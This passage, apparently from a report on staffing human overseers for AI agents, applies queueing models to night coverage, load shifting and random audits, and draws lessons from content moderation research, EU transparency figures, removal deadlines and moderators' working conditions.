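Gans and colleagues report that turnover in many call centres exceeds 50% a year and that recruiting and training a replacement can take two or three months. At those rates, the department would lose about ten people in the three months it takes to replace them, so it would have to start hiring before people leave.

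### Covering the night

Small night teams are inefficient. If each of the company's four departments sends 24 requests an hour at night, its load is 2 erlangs. With four overseers, the mean wait is 26 seconds, but they are idle half the time. With three, the mean wait would be 2.2 minutes. At four per department, the company has 16 people on duty for a load of 8 erlangs. A shared night queue would need only 11, with a mean wait of 25 seconds. Departments that prefer separate teams by day may still want to share one at night, provided the night staff know enough about each department's agents.

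Teams in different time zones can remove night work. Three sites eight hours apart could each cover the 13 posts during their own daytime, with 26 employees at each site. The total is still 78, because the number of hours to fill hasn't changed. The company saves night pay and has fewer tired overseers, but it has to hand over unfinished work between sites three times a day. If one site fails, the people who could cover for it are off duty.

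### Moving the agents' work instead

Most services have "little opportunity to inventory or backorder service requests", as Green and colleagues put it. A company can't control when customers call, but it can decide when its AI agents run. If a task isn't due until next week, the company can start it at an hour when overseers have time to answer the agent's questions. No published study appears to measure how much this saves, but the staffing formulas give an estimate.

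In the pool whose load varies between 20 and 60 erlangs, moving 16% of the requests from day to night would flatten the load at 40. The pool would then need 46 overseers at all hours, or 138 shifts a day instead of 159, which saves €6,720 a day at €40 an hour. All of the saving arises because eight-hour shifts can't follow the original curve closely. A team that could follow it exactly would need almost the same number of hours as the team with the flat load.

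Flattening the load, however, means more people work at night. A company that wants fewer night shifts has to move work into the day instead. Suppose a department receives 120 requests an hour around the clock, and three-quarters come from agents whose work can wait. If those agents run only from 9 am to 5 pm, the load rises to 25 erlangs during those hours and falls to 2.5 at other times. The department then needs 29 overseers by day and five for the other 16 hours. The total is 312 overseer-hours a day, the same as with 13 overseers around the clock, but the hours outside the day shift fall from 208 to 80. The company also has to run about 300 agents at once by day instead of 120, which may require computing capacity that stands idle at night.

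If agents run overnight and save their questions for the morning, an agent that asks once an hour on average and stops until it gets an answer will do only about one hour's work in a 16-hour night. Agents that switch to another task whenever they get stuck will keep working, but the overseers will arrive to a large pile of questions, which makes approval fatigue more likely. The best tasks for the night are therefore those that rarely raise questions.

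Non-urgent questions can also fill the gaps between urgent ones. Thirteen overseers with an urgent load of 10 erlangs have time for up to 36 more five-minute reviews an hour. But if they start a non-urgent review whenever they are free, every urgent request will arrive when all of them are busy. Even if urgent requests always go to the front of the queue, their mean wait rises from 29 to 100 seconds. The software can limit the increase by releasing a non-urgent question only when at least two or three overseers are free.

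## How content moderation teams are staffed and measured

Social media companies have run large queues of this kind for years. Software scans what people post and refers some of it to moderators, who do much the same job as the overseers of AI agents. Researchers have built queueing models for this work, and EU law requires the largest platforms to publish figures about it.

### How a post reaches a moderator

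According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and Meta removed less than 1% of them. No workforce could read them all, so a classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break the rules. Lykouris and Weng (2024) explain in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that platforms commonly set two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person.

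Reports from users also create work. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked at Facebook. Each review was a "job", and each queue held jobs of a similar kind, such as suspected hate speech from one region. A moderator could clear the post, act against it or pass the job to someone else. One report about a page could create separate jobs for many of its posts, so jobs sometimes arrived in groups.

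The thresholds for referring posts to moderators have to match the number of moderators on duty. If 50 are on duty, a review takes a minute on average, and the manager wants them busy 90% of the time, they can review 2,700 posts an hour. If users publish a million posts an hour, the software can refer only 0.27% of them. With ten moderators at night, it can refer about 0.05% and has to decide the rest alone.

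### Simulating Facebook's queues

Makhijani and colleagues at Facebook found that standard queueing formulas didn't fit its moderation work because arrival rates and staffing changed through the day, jobs moved between queues, and the harm from a post depended on how many people would see it. Their simulator, QUEST, instead replays past jobs with the moderators' actual schedules and skills. A manager can then change one thing, such as which site handles a queue, and compare the results.

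In one small example, moderators in Texas had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work. Giving them another queue raised the work by 3%, to 1,653 hours. The average time from a job's arrival to its decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). The team's spare time had shrunk from 59 hours to seven, and delays grew roughly in inverse proportion, as the Erlang C formula predicts.

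Facebook also used QUEST to choose the order of jobs. One formula ranked jobs by the estimated probability that they would need escalation, plus α times a term that grew with waiting time. A higher α meant fewer jobs missed their deadline, but urgent jobs waited longer. The published charts use simulated data with disguised scales, so they show the direction of this trade-off but not its size.

### Letting the queue decide what people review

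Fixed thresholds send the same kinds of post to people whether the queue is empty or full. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that compares the benefit of a review with the congestion it causes. In their model, the software knows how harmful each type of post is on average, but only a person can tell how harmful a particular post is. Let r be the expected loss per period if the software decides alone, and ℓ the number of periods during which people will see the post. The software asks for a review if

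β × r × ℓ ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting

where β sets how much weight errors get relative to delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* uses the same principle for its moving threshold.

They tested the rule on two types of simulated posts. Usually harmless posts had an average harm of −1 and borderline posts an average of 0.1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With these values, reviewing a borderline post prevents about four times as much loss as reviewing a usually harmless one. If posts stay visible for 500 periods and β has the value used in the paper's learning experiment, the software would refer a borderline post when at most five others were waiting, and a usually harmless one when at most one was.

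The simulated moderators could review about 63% of all posts on average, and far fewer in the last fifth of each cycle, when most moderators were away. The rule's loss stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark with the same staff. All five alternatives that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to arrival rates and staffing. Lykouris and Weng also proved that the excess loss under their rule grows no faster than the square root of ℓ, whereas it can grow in proportion to ℓ if the software decides everything alone or refers everything.

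The software learns only from moderators' decisions on the posts it refers to them. In another simulation, 95% of one type of post were harmful, but the software started without that information. A standard learning algorithm kept referring a different type because each review of that type had more to gain. In 100,000 periods it sent no posts of the harmful type to a person, so it never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solved this by adding a separate queue for types of post on which the software's estimates are uncertain. That queue holds at most one post, which the next free moderator reviews first.

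These results come from simulations and proofs that assume moderators are always right.

### Choosing the next review when labels may be wrong

A classifier can also decide which waiting posts a moderator sees first. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows how to allow for the classifier's mistakes. The usual rule gives priority to posts for which delay is more harmful and review is quicker, but it treats every label as correct. The paper's rule instead uses the average harm from delay among the posts that actually receive each label, and adjusts the review speed in the same way.

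Suppose delay does 20 times as much harm for a toxic comment as for a harmless one, and all reviews take equally long. If 60% of comments labelled toxic are toxic, their average weight is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 1 = 12.4. If 10% of comments labelled harmless are toxic, their average weight is 2.9. In the main version of the model, harm grows with the square of the delay, so priority is the weight times the time already waited. A comment labelled harmless therefore overtakes one labelled toxic once it has waited 4.3 times as long. Under the usual rule, it would have to wait 20 times as long.

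Lee and colleagues simulated a moderator's queue using real comments from CivilComments, a public dataset. Their classifier was right 88% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time on the group of comments it handled worst. A scheduling rule given perfect information about every comment produced the lowest possible cost. The corrected rule came about 30% closer to that cost than the usual rule. It also beat the best of 672 versions of a deep-learning scheduler, whose results varied widely with their settings.

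More accurate classifiers didn't always lower the cost of delay, because that cost depended on which posts they got wrong. Among classifiers with 80% to 85% accuracy, it differed by up to 15% to 20%. A company that compares risk classifiers for its agents should therefore test each one on a simulated queue as well as check its error rate.

The same paper chooses the classifier's threshold and the number of moderators together, by adding up the costs of errors, wages and delay. It sets the number of moderators equal to the offered load, which leaves no safety staffing. This works in the model because the model covers a limited period. A manager could use the method to choose a threshold, but would then need to add moderators.

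The model also gives each moderator a separate queue, because platforms often assign posts at random to share the mental burden fairly. Random assignment greatly lengthens the wait for short reviews. If the example department assigned its requests at random to thirteen overseers, the average wait would rise from 29 seconds to nearly 17 minutes.

### What the transparency reports show

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to report on moderation twice a year. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Platforms must also send a record of each decision to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two sources for the second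 half of 2025. The table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, and recall, the share of violating posts that the automated systems caught:

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 259 million | 169 million | 94% |
| Pinterest | 184 million | 169 million | 93% |
| Facebook | 172 million | 184 million | 52% |
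| Instagram | 56 million | 53 million | 73% |
| YouTube, without ads | 30 million | 0.2 million | 0.15% |
| X | 21 million | none | 99% |
| Snapchat | 20 million | 0.7 million | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 4 million | 0.15 million | 87% |

The two counts should match, but in several cases they are far apart. The figures on automation conflict too. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as manual, although it made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared. Comparisons between platforms are therefore unreliable.

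Facebook reported that its moderation software had an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall of only 52%. Accuracy was that high because almost all posts are harmless and the software gets those right. Similarly, if one in a thousand requests from AI agents is dangerous, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A manager therefore needs to know the team's recall, which is the share of dangerous requests it catches.

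Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. That leaves about 6.1 million removals for 3,738 moderators, or roughly 13 per person per working day. Moderators certainly review many more posts than that and leave most of them up, so removal figures can't be used to calculate their offered load.

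Platforms' response times vary widely. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes a test in which the monitoring group digiQ reported content it considered illegal. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the channel for ordinary users, while TikTok took half an hour. TikTok would rank far ahead on median response time, but it left up nearly 80% of the reported content. When reports came through special channels for expert organisations, platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content.

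### Why small languages get worse service

A moderator has to understand a post to judge it, so platforms can't pool moderators across all languages. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a report from the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, lists the moderators Meta counted for Facebook and Instagram together in late 2025. There were 2,961 for Spanish and 1,923 for Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. None of the eight platforms studied covered all 24 official EU languages. LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators, and TikTok had cut its number from 27 to 11 since 2023.

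Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about six employees. At that rate, three Estonian speakers working separate shifts could cover only half the week, and one Maltese speaker could cover a sixth of it. Almost 500 of the Spanish speakers would be on duty at any moment, though many of them probably also review posts from Latin America.

The smaller teams would be inefficient even if users posted only while a moderator was at work. By the square-root rule, 495 moderators sharing one queue could be busy 96% of the time while about a quarter of posts waited. To keep the share of waiting posts that low, a moderator working alone could be busy only about a quarter of the time. A platform that gives every language the same number of moderators per user will therefore review posts more slowly in languages with fewer users.

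One remedy is to give other people the work that doesn't require the scarce skill. Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that TikTok still had no moderators for Maltese but had added people who weren't assigned to any language. They can judge many images and videos. A company with two experts on its payment system could similarly send them only the questions that require their knowledge and let the general pool answer the rest.

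### One hour and 48 hours

Some legal deadlines act as service levels for moderation. EU Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a member state's authority orders its removal. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026, says platforms must also remove known identical copies. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). In May the FTC said it was investigating violations, but no penalty for a missed deadline under either law appears to be public.

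The one-hour limit requires someone to be available at night, even if there is hardly any work. If a platform received twelve orders a day and each took ten minutes, the load would be 0.08 erlangs. One person on duty would be idle 92% of the time, and the platform would still need six employees to fill the post around the clock. It would be cheaper to give the task to people already on duty for other work and put these orders at the front of their queue.

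With a 48-hour limit, a platform can leave most requests until the morning and spread a sudden rush over two days. It still can't close for the weekend, because a request that arrives at 5 pm on Friday is due by 5 pm on Sunday. Missing one deadline can also be expensive. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a single penalty would cost as much as over 1,300 hours of review.

The FTC (2026) suggests giving each removal request a number and sending updates to the person who made it. A numbered log would also record how long each request took.

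### Quotas, audits and harm

Much of what the public knows about moderators' working conditions comes from journalists and lawsuits. In 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge described a site in Phoenix where the outsourcing company Cognizant moderated posts for Facebook. Moderators there had an accuracy target of 95%. They got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day, in addition to lunch and two short breaks. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in 2022 that moderators in Nairobi were expected to decide each case in about 50 seconds.

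A small audit, like a handful of planted test cases, gives little information about one person's accuracy. If auditors check 50 decisions a week, a moderator whose true accuracy is 95% would score below the target in 46% of weeks by chance, while one whose true accuracy is 90% would still pass in 11% of weeks.

Utilisation is also hard to measure. Makhijani and colleagues say that moderators' productive hours often don't match their total hours. They use a lack of mouse or keyboard activity as a rough sign of inactivity and subtract inactive time from review time. This may work for quick decisions about posts, but an overseer who spends three minutes reading an agent's log without touching the mouse would appear idle. The manager would then underestimate both review time and offered load, and hire too few people.

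Moderators also suffer harm from what they have to watch. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. More than 140 former moderators had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to medical reports filed in December 2024 in a Kenyan case against Meta. These moderators were part of the lawsuit, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Overseers who approve software changes or payments face little of this risk, but quotas and constant monitoring could put them under similar pressure.

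### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms are now cutting their moderation staff. TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators in the first half of 2026, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it had two years earlier, although the number rose by 64 in the latest half-year. Meta's count fell from about 7,700 to 5,900 between its two most recent reports, and the company plans to replace moderators with AI systems, according to Social Media Today.

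AI probably explains only part of the decline, because the amount of moderation also changed. The Danish report cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after loosening its policies. A company that gives its moderators less to review needs fewer of them, even if its software is no better. Similarly, a company would need fewer overseers if it raised the threshold at which its agents ask a human, so a smaller team is not by itself evidence that the agents have become safer.

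The software still makes many mistakes. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok acted automatically on 93.8% of 112 million violating items in the second half of 2025, and later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million items.

### Which lessons apply to AI agents

A platform can tolerate millions of wrong removals because it can usually put the posts back. Users in the EU can challenge removals from the previous six months before an independent body, such as Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026). These bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This shows that the process corrects real mistakes, though 52% isn't the error rate for all removals, since people mostly challenge decisions they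 think are wrong.

Leaving a harmful post up is harder to reverse than removing a harmless one, because people may have seen or copied the post by the time a moderator removes it. Similarly, a payment that an agent was wrongly blocked from making can usually go out later, but the money from a wrongly approved one may be lost. A company can therefore let software block suspicious actions without waiting for a person, just as platforms remove posts first and correct mistakes on appeal. It should copy the platforms' practice of leaving a post up until someone complains only for actions that are easy to undo.

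Platforms also learn of mistakes from their users. EU users report over 400,000 items a month as illegal, including some that the classifiers missed. But when an agent wrongly changes a record in a company's database, there may be nobody to notice. Overseers therefore need to check some of the actions that agents didn't ask about. These checks would also give the software the examples it lacked in Lykouris and Weng's simulation.

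Suppose the department's agents make 6,000 decisions an hour and refer 120 of them to overseers. Checking another 12 at random would raise the load from 10 to 11 erlangs if each check took five minutes. With thirteen overseers, the average wait would rise from 29 seconds to 70. The department could avoid most of that delay by leaving the random checks for a quiet hour.

Erlang C assumes that new work keeps arriving however long the queue is, which suits moderation better than it suits agents that stop and wait. Moderators of a given platform also apply one set of rules to everyone's posts, while an overseer often has to know what a particular user asked the agent to do.
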